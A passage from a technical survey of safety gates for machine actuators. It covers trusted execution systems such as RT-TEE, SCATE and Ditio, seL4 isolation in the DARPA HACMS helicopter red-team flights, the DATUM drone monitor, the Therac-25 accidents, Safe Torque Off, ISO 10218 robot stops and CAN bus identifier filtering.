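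Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *RT-TEE*, designed a secure side that guarantees running time as well as isolation. It needs three things from the hardware:

- isolation that covers the whole system, so that every device request passes a check
- a secure timer, which interrupts the ordinary software and returns control to the trusted code
- a clock that software cannot change, so that the trusted code can measure real time

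RT-TEE schedules work at two levels. A top-level scheduler divides time between the secure side and the ordinary operating system, and each has its own scheduler for its tasks. The trusted computing base includes the top-level and secure-side schedulers, but not the operating system's more complex one. If the top-level scheduler reserves 4 ms of every 10 ms for flight control, the secure timer enforces that share whatever Linux does, and the designer can calculate in advance whether 4 ms is enough.

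A task can miss its deadline despite having enough processor time if another task is using the bus to the motors. RT-TEE therefore has two I/O monitors. The spatial monitor checks the device address and parameters of each request, and the temporal monitor limits how long an untrusted task may occupy a device.

The researchers tested RT-TEE on a simulated rover and plane, and on both a simulated and a real quadcopter. They also ran a separate simulation, described in *Demo*, a short 2023 paper by Wang, Li and colleagues, using data recorded in a machine hall. In this simulation, an attacker who controlled the ordinary operating system halved the processor's frequency during a flight. A task that normally needs 3 ms could then need up to 6 ms, more than the 4 ms reserved in the example above. Without RT-TEE, the simulated drone's position error exceeded 3 metres on part of the route, enough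 to hit machinery. With RT-TEE, the spatial monitor rejected the frequency change while critical tasks were running, and the error stayed small.

The simulation also shows that a gate has to check more than motor commands, because the attacker changed only the processor's speed and never sent a false motor command.

Other researchers have also put a real-time scheduler inside OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure side, according to FOSDEM's *Keeping safety-critical programs alive when Linux isn’t able to*. RT-TEE's group has since studied recovery after an attack. In *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Li, Wang and Zhang found that a simulated ground robot had to recover within 0.2 seconds to stay within 0.4 metres of its path, but restarting its program took 3.56 seconds.

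The Gecko system restores a saved state instead of restarting. It also makes the settings of sensors and actuators read-only after start-up, which avoids several seconds of recalibration. Tasks met 83.3% of their deadlines during recovery, and the protection added 8.28% to normal running time. But Gecko relies on a trusted operating system and needs a separate monitor to detect the attack, so it can't replace RT-TEE.

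### SCATE: checking some commands

SCATE grew out of Contego-TEE, a system that checks every command. *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (Hasan and Mohan, 2019) describes three kinds of rule it uses: which task may use which actuator, which commands suit the machine's current state, and how many commands a task may send in a given time. If a command fails a check, the system ignores it or sends a safe one instead.

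Switching to the secure side for every command takes too long on some machines. Hasan and Mohan (2023), in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, measured about 66 ms per switch on a Raspberry Pi 3 with Linux and OP-TEE. Their test rover follows a line on the ground and sends four commands every 200 ms, two for the wheels' speeds and two for their directions. Checking all four took 261 ms, so their system, SCATE, checks only two in each round, chosen at random.

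If an attacker falsifies one command per round, and each command is equally likely to be chosen:

- chance that the false command passes one round unchecked: 2/4 = 1/2
- chance that it passes five rounds running: (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%

Five rounds take one second, so a persistent attacker is unlikely to stay hidden for long. But the first false command gets through half the time. If the attacker falsifies two commands in one round, SCATE catches both only one time in six.

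A designer can give important commands more weight so that SCATE checks them more often. A calculation based on game theory then sets the probability of checking each command, assuming that the attacker responds to the designer's choices. The total number of checks stays the same, so checking one command more often means checking another less often. In one of Hasan and Mohan's examples, SCATE makes two checks among three commands, covering two of them 75% of the time and the third 50% of the time.

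The researchers also tested a flight controller, a robotic arm and a syringe pump, with 1,000 trials each. The table compares the measured delays with those expected from random selection with equal probabilities. Full checking would have found the attack in the first round, so any round after that is an extra round.

| Machine | Commands checked per round | Chance of passing one round | Extra rounds expected: mean / 99th percentile | Extra rounds measured: mean / 99th percentile |
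|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 2 of 4 | 50% | 1 / 6 | 1 / 3 |
| Flight controller | 2 of 5 | 60% | 1.5 / 9 | 2 / 8 |
| Robotic arm | 2 of 4 | 50% | 1 / 6 | 3 / 12 |
| Syringe pump | 3 of 7 | 57% | 1.3 / 8 | 2 / 8 |

The rover and the arm should have the same delays, but detection took on average three times as long for the arm. The game-theory calculation may have produced unequal probabilities even though Hasan and Mohan gave all commands the same weight. A designer should therefore measure the delay for each command rather than rely on the simple calculation.

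#### What one unchecked command can do

The harm from a false command depends on whether a later command can undo it. If the rover receives a wrong wheel speed, it starts to leave the line, but a correct speed 200 ms later may bring it back. A wrong angle can stop the robotic arm from returning to pick up the next object. Hasan and Mohan warn that a false command to the quadcopter's front-right motor can stop the propeller and make the aircraft fall at once. At the 99th percentile, detection takes eight extra rounds, or 1.6 seconds. A freely falling object drops about 12.5 metres in that time. No later command can remove excess medicine that the syringe pump has injected.

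Random checks therefore suit commands whose effects are small and reversible. If a single command can injure someone, the system needs to check it every time, even if the designer has to leave other commands unchecked or slow the control loop.

#### Is selective checking necessary?

Most of the rover's 261 ms is switching time, because four switches at 66 ms each take about 264 ms. Hasan and Mohan attribute the long switch to the series of software calls that Linux and OP-TEE make. In a simulated microcontroller with simpler software, a switch took 2 ms, so four would take 8 ms of the 200. M2MON's check takes 28 µs on real hardware, less than 1/2,000 of the time SCATE takes to switch once.

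Before dropping any checks, a designer should try to reduce the time spent switching. If the control program can calculate all four commands before sending any of them, it could pass them to the secure side in one switch. That would take about 66 ms, leaving most of the 200 ms for the checks and the program's other work.

Checking the commands together would also solve a coverage problem. In SCATE, the control program calls the secure side only for the commands selected for checking and sends the rest directly to the motors, so the builder can't reserve the motors for the secure side. An attacker who can rewrite the control program could presumably make it skip the calls. If the builder did reserve the motors, every command would need a switch to the secure side, and selective checking would save little time.

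Contego-TEE has a similar weakness because part of the code that forwards commands to the secure side is a patch to the ordinary Linux kernel. Contego-TEE can stop a program with access to the motors from sending false commands, but an attacker who controls the kernel could probably remove the patch. TRUST.IO avoids this because a direct write to a reserved device causes a fault that the secure side handles.

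### Ditio: a protected record of register accesses

Ditio records device activity without refusing anything. It is meant for situations such as a confidential meeting, where the host wants evidence that nobody's phone used its camera. Mirzamohammadi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Ditio*, combine a hypervisor with TrustZone. The hypervisor uses trap-and-emulate to record the operating system's accesses to the device's registers. The secure side protects the log:

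1. The hypervisor writes the register, the value and the time to a buffer of at most 8 kB.
2. When the buffer is full, the hypervisor passes it to the secure side.
3. The secure side adds a file number from a counter, encrypts the contents, and adds a code that reveals later changes.
4. The ordinary operating system stores the file. It can delete the file, but it can't read it or change it without detection.

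The secure side creates a new encryption key when logging starts and after each restart, and shares it with an outside server. The server's reply includes the time, so the timestamps can be corrected if the phone's clock is wrong. The server later decrypts the files for the auditor.

| What the auditor receives | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Files 1 to 5, with a stop event in file 5 | The log is complete |
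| Files 1, 2, 4 and 5 | File 3 is missing |
| Files 1 to 4, with no stop event | The end of the log is missing |
| A start-up with no shutdown before it | The power failed, and the last entries may be lost |
| No files | Nobody turned logging on, or somebody is withholding the log |

Ditio can't force anyone to hand over the log, so the host has to decide in advance how to treat missing files. It also can't detect a second, hidden camera. If the operating system doesn't store the files, Ditio keeps up to 16 MB of them in memory. At that limit, it holds up further register writes, so the camera may stop working but can't run without a record.

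#### From register values to "the camera was off"

A log entry such as "wrote 1 to this register" means nothing without a description of the device. On the Nexus 5 phone, one register is enough to show whether the camera is on, because the phone turns on the camera's clock whenever it uses the camera. Mirzamohammadi and colleagues needed 13 lines of code to describe this, though one of them spent a few days writing it. Suppose a meeting lasts from 14:00 to 15:00, and bit 0 of the register controls the clock:

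| Time | Entry | Inferred state |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:01 | Write, bit 0 = 0 | Off |
| 14:31:07 | Write, bit 0 = 1 | On |
| 14:33:40 | Write, bit 0 = 0 | Off |
| 15:00:00 | Logging stops | Off until the end |

The auditor asks Ditio's analysis tool whether the clock was on at any time between 14:00 and 15:00. The tool turns the question into a program, which checks the log and finds that the clock was on for 2 minutes 33 seconds. The researchers proved mathematically that the translation preserves the meaning of the question, so the phone's owner can't blame the result on a translation error. The proof assumes that the description of the device is correct.

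The first entry matters because an auditor needs a record of the register's value when logging started. Without it, if the camera was already on and nobody accessed the register afterwards, the log would be empty while the camera was still running. The auditor also has to rule out writes by DMA, which the hypervisor doesn't trap.

Ditio was built for cameras and microphones, but its method should also work for a motor's timer. Logged values of 1,500 and 2,000 would be translated into "centred" and "turned to one side", each with a time. This record would show the commanded angle, but not whether the shaft reached it.

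Logging had no noticeable effect on the camera's frame rate, but raised the phone's power consumption by up to 17%. The log grew by 16 kB a minute (about 23 MB a day) when it recorded only the relevant register, and by 84 MB a minute (about 121 GB a day) when it recorded every register in the same block of memory.

The phone tests did not include the full protection, because manufacturers lock the hypervisor and the secure side on phones they sell. On the Nexus 5, the recorder ran in the operating system's kernel, so that kernel had to be trusted. The full design ran on an Arm development board, but the board's counter was stuck at 31, so the researchers had to imitate it in software.

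A register log also doesn't show whether the control program worked properly. *ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides signed evidence that a machine carried out its mission correctly and on time. The owner chooses which parts of the program to measure in detail, because measuring everything would slow the machine too much.

### Do drivers belong on the secure side?

Moving a driver to the secure side protects it from Linux but puts its bugs where they can do the most damage. Nasahl and colleagues cited an estimate of 1 to 25 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, which would mean 10 to 250 bugs in a 10,000-line driver. They also noted in 2020 that operating systems on the secure side often lacked defences that were standard elsewhere, such as placing code at unpredictable addresses.

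RT-TEE's answer is to use very small drivers for trusted tasks. A real-time program sends a device much the same messages each time, so the developers record those messages in advance and the driver replays them. The robotic gripper that Hasan and Mohan used to demonstrate Contego-TEE is simple enough to show how little such a driver needs. Each movement of the gripper takes four one-byte messages:

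- open (pulse value 577): 0, 0, 65, 2
- close (pulse value 420): 0, 0, 164, 1

A driver for these two movements needs only eight bytes of data and the code to send them. It can't do anything else with the gripper, which is also a safety advantage. The method is less suitable for a device whose replies vary, because a recorded exchange can't handle an unexpected error.

Ordinary programs still need the device's other functions. RT-TEE handles their requests with full drivers that run in a sandbox on the secure side (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, *Real-time Availability in Safety-Critical Cyber-physical Systems*, 2024). As in M2MON, a modified GCC compiler builds the sandbox. This removes the need to trust the full drivers, but it answers only part of the objection because RT-TEE's security still depends on the sandbox and its compiler.

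The systems differ in what they have to trust:

| System | On the secure side | Also trusted |
|---|---|---|
| RT-TEE | Two schedulers, I/O monitors, small drivers, sandboxed full drivers | The sandbox's compiler |
| SCATE | OP-TEE and the checking rules | The program that passes on the selected commands |
| Ditio | Encryption, file numbering and the link to the server | The hypervisor and the server |
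| TRUST.IO | A fault handler, with no kernel | The phone or server that approves commands |

TRUST.IO shows that a gate doesn't always need its own driver. The ordinary driver stays in Linux, and the secure side performs only the register writes it approves. This works well for a servo, where one value sets the angle. For a device that needs a long sequence of writes, the secure-side handler would have to track the sequence to know what each write does, so it would end up containing much of a driver.

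Even a small secure side can have *semantic-gap* flaws, which arise when it acts on a request without enough information about the program that sent it. *MATEE* addresses these flaws with pointer authentication, an Arm feature that attaches a cryptographic check to memory addresses.

Nasahl and colleagues propose running trusted code on a separate processor in the same chip. Their design replaces TrustZone's single bit with identifiers for the core, the program and the device, so it can give two trusted programs access to different devices. It also moves some of the operating system's work into hardware. They built a prototype on an FPGA, but adopting the design would require a new chip.

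Developers who must use existing chips can instead reduce the chance of errors in the trusted software. Mirzamohammadi and colleagues built Ditio with Xen, a general-purpose hypervisor that does far more than Ditio needs. They suggest replacing it with a hypervisor or microkernel that has been mathematically proven correct, as seL4 has been.

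## The seL4 helicopter: giving each device to one program

If only one small program can write to a device's registers, every other program has to send that program a request to use the device. The builder can then put the check and the log in that program. M2MON checks every register access, but this program needs only one check per request, however many register writes the request takes.

This works only if the kernel keeps all other programs away from the registers. seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of C, and its developers have a machine-checked proof that it keeps programs apart. From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which paid Boeing and several research groups to try seL4 on a full-sized helicopter.

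### From a capability to a register

A *capability* is an unforgeable right that a program holds. In seL4 it combines a reference to an object, such as a page of memory, with permissions, such as reading or writing. The kernel stores the capabilities itself, and programs can reach objects only through them, as seL4's developers explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. A program that knows the address of the timer's registers still can't use them without a capability for the page that contains them.

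For the servo on the camera mount, a builder could arrange this:

1. When the machine starts, the kernel gives the first program, the initialiser, capabilities for all the memory it doesn't need itself, including the pages of device registers.
2. The initialiser follows a description that the builder has prepared. It maps the timer's page into the servo driver's address space and gives no other program a capability for that page.
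3. It creates an *endpoint*, an object for passing messages. The driver gets the right to receive from it, and the program that aims the camera gets the right to send to it.
4. To centre the camera, the aiming program sends "90 degrees" to the endpoint.
5. The driver checks the angle against its limits, logs the request and stores 1,500 to the timer.

The final store is an ordinary one and doesn't involve the kernel. An attacker who takes over another program on the machine can't write to the timer, or even send the driver a request.

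A real system contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, so builders generate the description with tools. With Microkit, the tool that Amorim and colleagues used for their drone, the builder lists the memory regions in a file and states which program gets each one. One of their regions covers the registers of a serial port. A program can reach only the regions that the file assigns to it.

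The driver's log should also identify the sender of each message. seL4 can attach a *badge*, a fixed number, to each sender's capability and deliver the badge with every message, so one program can't impersonate another. This comes close to the foolproof identification that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted.

On an ordinary Linux machine, a driver's log omits writes from any other program that has mapped the device's registers. Here no other program can map them, so the log can cover every command that a processor core sends to the servo, although a bug in the driver could still make it skip a record. The builder should send the records to a separate logging program so that a driver fault can't change old ones.

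A driver that never replies can also leave the program that sent the request waiting forever. *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), Rockwell Collins' final report on the helicopter project, describes placing a small queue program between the two to prevent this. The queue program takes the request from the sender and notifies the driver, so neither can block the other.

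### What the proofs cover

The central proof establishes *functional correctness*, meaning the kernel's C code does only what its formal specification predicts. The developers then proved security properties of that specification. If the set-up gives the camera software no route to the timer, no later sequence of system calls can create one. The camera software also can't read or change another program's data without permission. It might still infer something from how long operations take, because the proofs don't cover timing.

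The proofs in an early paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. On some processors, the developers no longer have to assume this of the compiler, because a tool checks its output. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, people still review the boot code, handwritten assembly and processor cache management.

The builder's description matters just as much, because even a correct kernel will enforce a mistaken description. If the description gives the timer's page to the web server, the kernel will let the web server use that page. CAmkES, the tool that the HACMS developers used, generates the detailed description from a diagram of the system's components, along with a proof that the description matches the diagram. The proof about the initialiser covers a precise model of that program but not its code.

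The developers also calculated the longest time the kernel can take for one operation. On a 572 MHz ARM11 processor, the limit was 1 ms, although most operations take a few microseconds. That limit is too long for a robot joint that needs a command every millisecond. The newer cores in the project's quadcopter have no guaranteed limit, because Arm stopped publishing the timing details needed for the calculation.

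### Devices that use DMA

Capabilities don't restrict devices that use DMA, so a driver that controls such a device can make it write to memory the driver can't reach. Rockwell Collins warns that a malicious driver could overwrite the kernel this way, and that outsiders could do the same by attacking a complex network card. A capability for the registers of a DMA device may therefore give its holder control of the whole machine.

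Before the isolation result applies to devices, the builder has to add something for each kind:

| Component | What the builder must add |
|---|---|
| Timer without DMA | Nothing for the timer, but no other bus master may reach its registers |
| DMA device behind an IOMMU | Correct IOMMU tables, in force before the device can start a transfer |
| DMA device without an IOMMU | Trust in its driver, hardware and firmware; otherwise the device must stay off |
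| Debug port | A lock |

The IOMMU is the better protection for a complex device, but seL4's verified configurations exclude it on both Arm and Intel processors, so the proof doesn't cover a system that uses it. The unverified code that manages the IOMMU may contain an error, but using it is usually still the better choice on a machine with a network card, which could otherwise write anywhere in memory.

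Drivers aren't proved correct either, and in HACMS they caused more delay and debugging than anything else. One driver failed to clear an interrupt properly, which eventually made the project's quadcopter fail under full load. The developers fixed the bug two weeks before a demonstration. Another driver ran 33% slow. If the servo's timer ran at two-thirds of its proper speed, a 1.5 ms pulse would last 2.25 ms and turn the camera to the end of its travel, even though the driver had checked and logged a correct request. Termite generates drivers from a description of the device, which prevents some of these errors, but it can't generate the code that manages DMA queues.

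### How Boeing divided the helicopter

The Unmanned Little Bird is a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Its flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls. A separate mission computer communicates with the ground station, manages the camera and sends navigation commands to the flight computer. Originally the mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, with no barriers between the parts of the software.

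DARPA hired a *red team*, professional testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team broke into the original software within an hour. The testers could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

Boeing's engineers first moved the whole program into a virtual machine on seL4. This improved nothing by itself, but it let them split the program up. They rewrote the critical parts in Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors. They also replaced the old processor because it lacked the features seL4 needs to run virtual machines.

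| Part of the mission computer | Final form |
|---|---|
| Authentication of messages from the ground | New program directly on seL4 |
| Check of what each ground station may control | New program directly on seL4 |
| Navigation and link to the flight computer | New programs directly on seL4 |
| Camera control | Old code in a Linux virtual machine |
| Flight-data recorder | Old code in a second Linux virtual machine |

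The flight computer, rather than any of these programs, wrote to the registers that move the rotor controls. It ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such proofs. seL4 protected only the route to the flight computer. Cofer and colleagues considered this arrangement acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

### Two attacks in flight

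The red team had the design documents, the source code and the finished programs. It also received root access to the camera's virtual machine, as if an earlier attack had succeeded there. Fisher confirms in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the team installed its own code beside the camera software. From there it tried to reach the rest of the mission computer.

The final demonstration took place in Arizona on 9 February 2017, with a safety pilot aboard. (DARPA mentions two test pilots.) It included two attacks:

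- **A virus from a maintenance device.** The helicopter had a USB port for storing flight data, although US military systems usually restrict such ports, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). With the old software, a virus that entered there disabled the camera. With the new software, it stayed in the recorder's virtual machine.
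- **A compromised camera.** The helicopter can circle whatever point the camera is looking at. Boeing changed the camera software to report a false point outside the permitted area, and the helicopter began to follow it. A new *geofence* program, which compares position and speed with a permitted rectangle, made it circle inside the boundary instead.

Isolation stopped the virus but could not have stopped the false coordinates, because the camera software had permission to send coordinates. Only the geofence, which checks the helicopter's position, prevented the harm. The geofence is a rectangle with no height limits, so it would not prevent a descent into the ground within the permitted area.

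The project's quadcopter was built on the same IRIS+ model that M2MON's developers used, and it went through a similar test. Attackers who controlled its camera software couldn't read the radio's encryption keys. They then overloaded the virtual machine until it crashed, but the drone kept flying, and its operator restarted the camera software by radio. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, reports that the drone also withstood attackers at the DEF CON security conference.

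The red team, which had the source code, found no exploitable weakness in the rewritten parts of either aircraft. Its final report called them resilient against "most forms of attack".

### What the flights did not test

Anyone can jam a radio link, so the project excluded jamming. It also excluded attacks that exploit hardware defects. Neither of the two attacks made during flight used DMA.

The system flown on the Little Bird helicopter was not fully proved. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* lists the complete set of proofs for a single Arm architecture, but the helicopter's mission computer had an Intel processor. In 2017 the proof for 64-bit Intel processors still had gaps between the design and the C code. The later list of verified configurations includes those processors, but without the virtualisation features that the helicopter used to run Linux. The flights are still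 good evidence that the design resists capable attackers.

The builders protected the controls but left the flight-data recorder in the virtual machine with the untrusted code. The virus had entered that virtual machine, so it could presumably have changed the record an accident investigator would rely on. A second record, written by the program that sends commands to the flight computer, would have survived.

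Adoption has been slow. Amorim and colleagues note that the autopilot from HACMS was never widely used. Collins Aerospace (2025) describes an initial integration of seL4 as part of work on its mission software for air vehicles.

### Valid commands that do harm

The main objection to this design is that the program holding the device may pass on a harmful command from an authorised user. Cofer and colleagues accepted this risk in HACMS. They assumed that an authorised user may issue any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, because they thought it wrong to limit in advance what a military operator may do. An attacker who takes over the ground station can therefore issue any command too.

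Amorim and colleagues therefore put a content check behind the isolation. Their design has two virtual machines on seL4, one for the network software and one for the flight software. A message in MAVLink, which defines more than 300 commands, takes this route:

1. The network side receives the message, decodes it and writes it to a small shared area of memory.
2. A program on the flight side reads it from there.
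3. DATUM, a monitor, checks the command's values and its place in the sequence of messages.
4. If the command obeys the rules, DATUM forwards it to the flight software.

An attacker who controls the network software can still write messages to the shared memory but can't bypass the monitor. However, DATUM appears to share a virtual machine with the flight software, so it has less protection than M2MON from faults in that virtual machine.

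The researchers tested the design in simulation with two autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, on a course of 25 waypoints.

| Configuration | ArduPilot: delay, memory | PX4: delay, memory |
|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 3.4 ms, 39 MB | 1.0 ms, 90 MB |
| With seL4 isolation | 3.8 ms, 71 MB | 6.7 ms, 121 MB |
| With isolation and DATUM | 4.1 ms, 85 MB | 6.9 ms, 135 MB |

In both cases, the monitor adds about 14 MB and a delay of about 0.25 ms, which is within the margin of error. Isolation adds far more, especially for PX4. The researchers attribute this to the way the virtual machines exchange messages by continuously checking shared memory, and expect that improving it would reduce the delay. An extra 6 ms hardly matters for a command from a human operator, but it would be far too long for the robot joint.

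DATUM detected all three attacks in the tests: an unsafe setting, a parachute release at the wrong time, and a list of waypoints that didn't match its announced length. But the researchers sent these messages straight to the monitor instead of attacking the complete system through its network software, and they didn't report a false alarm rate.

One of their example rules also needs correction. It is meant to limit how fast the drone may tilt, because earlier research found that a rate just above PX4's default could cause a crash when related settings were high. The limit is the product of three settings, each with an adjustable weight (*m*), and one of those settings is zero by default:

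- limit: (*m*₁ × 6.5) × (*m*₂ × 0.15) × (*m*₃ × 0) = 0 degrees a second

The monitor would therefore refuse even the default rate of 220. With positive weights, the limit also rises with the settings, although high settings make a fast tilt dangerous. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (2026) deals with verified checkers for MAVLink, but a verified checker will still reliably enforce a bad rule.

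### One parachute command

ArduPilot's documentation states when a drone may release its parachute. The motors must be armed, the drone must not be in either of two acrobatic modes or gaining height, and it must be above a minimum altitude. Earlier researchers found that the software didn't enforce these conditions when the command came by radio. Suppose the minimum is 10 metres and the drone is at 40, with its motors armed and in a normal flight mode:

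| Command to release the parachute | Isolation alone | Isolation and content check |
|---|---|---|
| From the camera software, which has no right to send it | Refused | Refused |
| From the authorised ground station, while climbing | Released | Refused |
| From the authorised ground station, while falling | Released | Released |
| From the authorised ground station, while hovering over a motorway | Released | Released |

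The check catches the second command because somebody wrote a rule about climbing. Nobody wrote one about motorways, so the last command passes.

A rule can also block a command that would have helped. Amorim and colleagues describe a skilled pilot who releases the parachute outside normal conditions to slow the drone before a head-on collision. They accept this loss because unskilled pilots may wreck a drone by mistake, and they note that engineers can adjust the rules. That seems right for a civilian drone. A military operator could have an override that needs a second person's approval and leaves a record, which would preserve most of the freedom HACMS aimed for without giving it to anyone who steals one password.

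The parachute rule also relies on the barometer. If a faulty driver reports a constant height while the drone climbs, the monitor allows the release, so the barometer and its driver belong to the trusted computing base.

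## Interlocks and filters outside the computer

Most of the gates described so far are on the chip that issues the commands or in its software, so the builder has to trace every route through the chip to be sure none bypasses them. The builder can also put a gate outside the computer, on the wire to the motor or on the motor's power supply. A command then has to pass that gate whether it came from a driver, a DMA transfer or a debug port.

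An *interlock* prevents an action unless some condition holds, like the switch that keeps a microwave oven off while its door is open. Engineers built interlocks into dangerous machines long before computers controlled them. In the 1980s, one medical device manufacturer relied on software for much of this protection, and patients died.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with electrons or X-rays. In slides on the accidents, Feitelson counts 11 machines in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known massive overdoses by these machines between June 1985 and January 1987.

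To make X-rays, the machine needed an electron beam with about 100 times the current it used for direct electron treatment. The beam hit a target, and a metal filter evened out the X-rays. A turntable moved the right parts into place for each kind of treatment. If the high-current beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it reached the patient without first passing through the target and filter.

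The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. According to Leveson's *Safeware*, AECL relied more on software for these functions in the Therac-25. That software contained a *race condition*, an error that appears only when events happen in a particular order or at a particular speed. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator corrected a treatment from X-rays to electrons within about eight seconds, and the software missed part of the change.

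A physicist in Chicago later found the same error in the Therac-20. Leveson and Turner report that it blew fuses there, but the protective circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt. The two machines allow an unusually direct comparison of the error's effects with and without such circuits.

*The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that AECL's first safety analysis left out the software, although nearly all the responsibility for safety rested on it. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes a later analysis that did examine the code. The inspectors found the code that shuts off the beam straightforward and asked for no further hardware interlocks there. They also found no error in the code that selects the beam's energy and scans it across the patient, but it was too complex for them to be confident, so AECL began adding interlocks that did not depend on the computer. A reasonable rule for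 other machines is to require a safeguard outside the software when nobody can verify the software and its failure could kill someone.

### How Safe Torque Off works

For electric motors, the usual gate of this kind is *Safe Torque Off* (STO), defined in the international standard IEC 61800-5-2. A typical industrial motor has three windings and turns when a *drive* feeds them currents that rise and fall in sequence. Six transistors in the drive switch these currents. Small chips called gate drivers turn the transistors on and off, following pulses from the drive's processor. Every command to the motor, whatever its route, reaches the six gate drivers as pulses.

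Texas Instruments (2017) describes a design that cuts the power to those chips:

1. While the machine may run, two inputs on the drive each receive 24 V.
2. Somebody presses the emergency stop or opens a safety gate, and an external relay or safety controller removes the voltage from both inputs.
3. One input switches off the supply to the gate drivers' control side, and the other switches off the supply to their power side.
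4. The gate drivers can no longer turn on the transistors, so the motor produces no torque.
5. The processor may go on sending pulses, but they have no effect.

No register value can then make the motor produce torque, even if a debug tool rewrites the drive's whole program.

Losing the voltage on either input triggers the function, so a single switch that sticks closed doesn't defeat it. A later concept from Texas Instruments (2022) makes the two channels less alike by blocking the pulses as well as cutting the gate drivers' supply. The testing company TÜV SÜD assessed it as capable of SIL 3, the highest safety level for machines. The safety figures in an ABB drive manual's *Safe torque off function* apply only if installers use both channels.

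Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)* gives a failure rate for one such drive of under 3 dangerous failures per billion hours, with a lifetime of 20 years:

- hours in 20 years: 20 × 8,760 = 175,200
- chance of a dangerous failure: 175,200 × 3 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.053%, or about 1 in 1,900

Aerotech also sets a schedule for manual tests, from once a year to once a day depending on the safety rating the machine needs. A builder who claims a rating for a machine has to keep to its schedule.

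A motor with permanent magnets can still jerk once if two of the six transistors fail as short circuits. The movement is at most 180 degrees divided by the motor's number of pole pairs. A motor with four pairs could turn up to 45 degrees, which a 100:1 gearbox reduces to 0.45 degrees at the robot's joint.

### What Safe Torque Off cannot do

STO removes the torque but doesn't brake. A running motor coasts to a stop, and a raised arm falls unless a mechanical brake holds it. A legged robot collapses and a drone drops, which is why M2MON's last resort was a parachute. STO also doesn't disconnect the drive from the mains, so an electrician still has to isolate the drive before touching the wires.

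Some machines therefore let the drive's software slow the motor first and cut the torque after a set delay. Aerotech warns that its software has no safety rating, so engineers must not count on this braking when they assess the machine's safety. If the tip of an arm moves at 1 m/s and the delay is half a second, faulty software could let the tip travel another 0.5 m before the torque is cut, or farther if it speeds the arm up.

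While both STO inputs receive 24 V, the drive carries out any movement the processor commands, whether or not it is appropriate. IEC 61800-5-2 also defines functions that limit a motor's speed, direction or position, and these catch more mistakes. But a robot could still put the wrong medicine on a tray while staying within all of these limits.

### Robots under ISO 10218:2025

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the complete installation, including fences, sensors and tools. The 2025 edition incorporated an earlier specification on robots that work close to people.

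The standard requires the robot to be able to stop safely but leaves the choice of circuit to the manufacturer. Most robots use STO for at least part of this. Machine builders distinguish three categories of stop:

| Stop category | What happens | Role of STO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | Acts immediately |
| 1 | The robot brakes under control, then the motors lose power | Acts when the robot has stopped, or after a set time |
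| 2 | The robot brakes under control and the motors keep their power | Usually acts only if a monitor detects movement afterwards |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off.

The arrangement works the same way whether an engineer wrote the robot's program or a neural network learned the task from demonstrations. In a typical robot with a learned controller, the network calculates a target position for each joint, and the robot's ordinary controller passes the targets to the drives. A separate safety controller reads the joint sensors, detects people and controls the STO inputs without needing the network's output. If someone is programming the robot inside the fence and the limit is 250 mm/s, the safety controller stops the arm when it moves faster, whatever targets the network calculated.

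The same separation lets an engineer calculate how close a person may come before the robot has to stop. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that moves at 1 m/s, and that the safety system takes 0.1 s to react and the arm 0.3 s to brake evenly:

- the person's movement: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m
- the arm's movement before braking: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m
- the arm's movement while braking: 1 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m
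- minimum distance: 0.89 m, plus allowances for sensor errors and an outstretched hand

This calculation does not depend on how well the network learned its task, which is a considerable advantage because nobody can list in advance everything a large network might command. The load does matter, since an arm with a heavy workpiece takes longer to brake. The calculation covers only the collision, so the risk assessment has to deal separately with other hazards, such as hot oil that a robot may spill from a pan when it stops.

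A poor controller will trigger many stops. These stops reduce production time and give the operators a reason to bypass the sensor, so a factory should count them and find out why they happen.

### Blocking messages on a vehicle's bus

In a car, a gate on the wire handles messages instead of power. The control units for the brakes, the radio and the engine often share a pair of wires called a *CAN bus* (Controller Area Network). Each message begins with an identifier that indicates what the message is about but doesn't prove who sent it. On an ordinary bus, a compromised radio can therefore send a message that the brake control unit accepts as a genuine request.

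Each unit connects to the bus through a *transceiver*, a chip that converts the unit's signals to voltages on the wires. NXP's TJA115x transceivers also filter the unit's messages. The manufacturer loads a list of the identifiers that the unit may send. If the unit tries to send a message with any other identifier, the transceiver spoils the message so that no receiver accepts it, then blocks the unit from sending for a while. The filter needs no encryption and doesn't rely on the unit's software.

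Suppose the radio may send the 32 identifiers from 0x400 to 0x41F (in hexadecimal), out of the 2,048 that an 11-bit identifier allows. A rule for this can compare only the first six bits, which must be 100000:

- station name, 0x405: **100 000**0 0101, which matches, so the message passes
- brake request, 0x120: **001 001**0 0000, which doesn't match, so the transceiver blocks it

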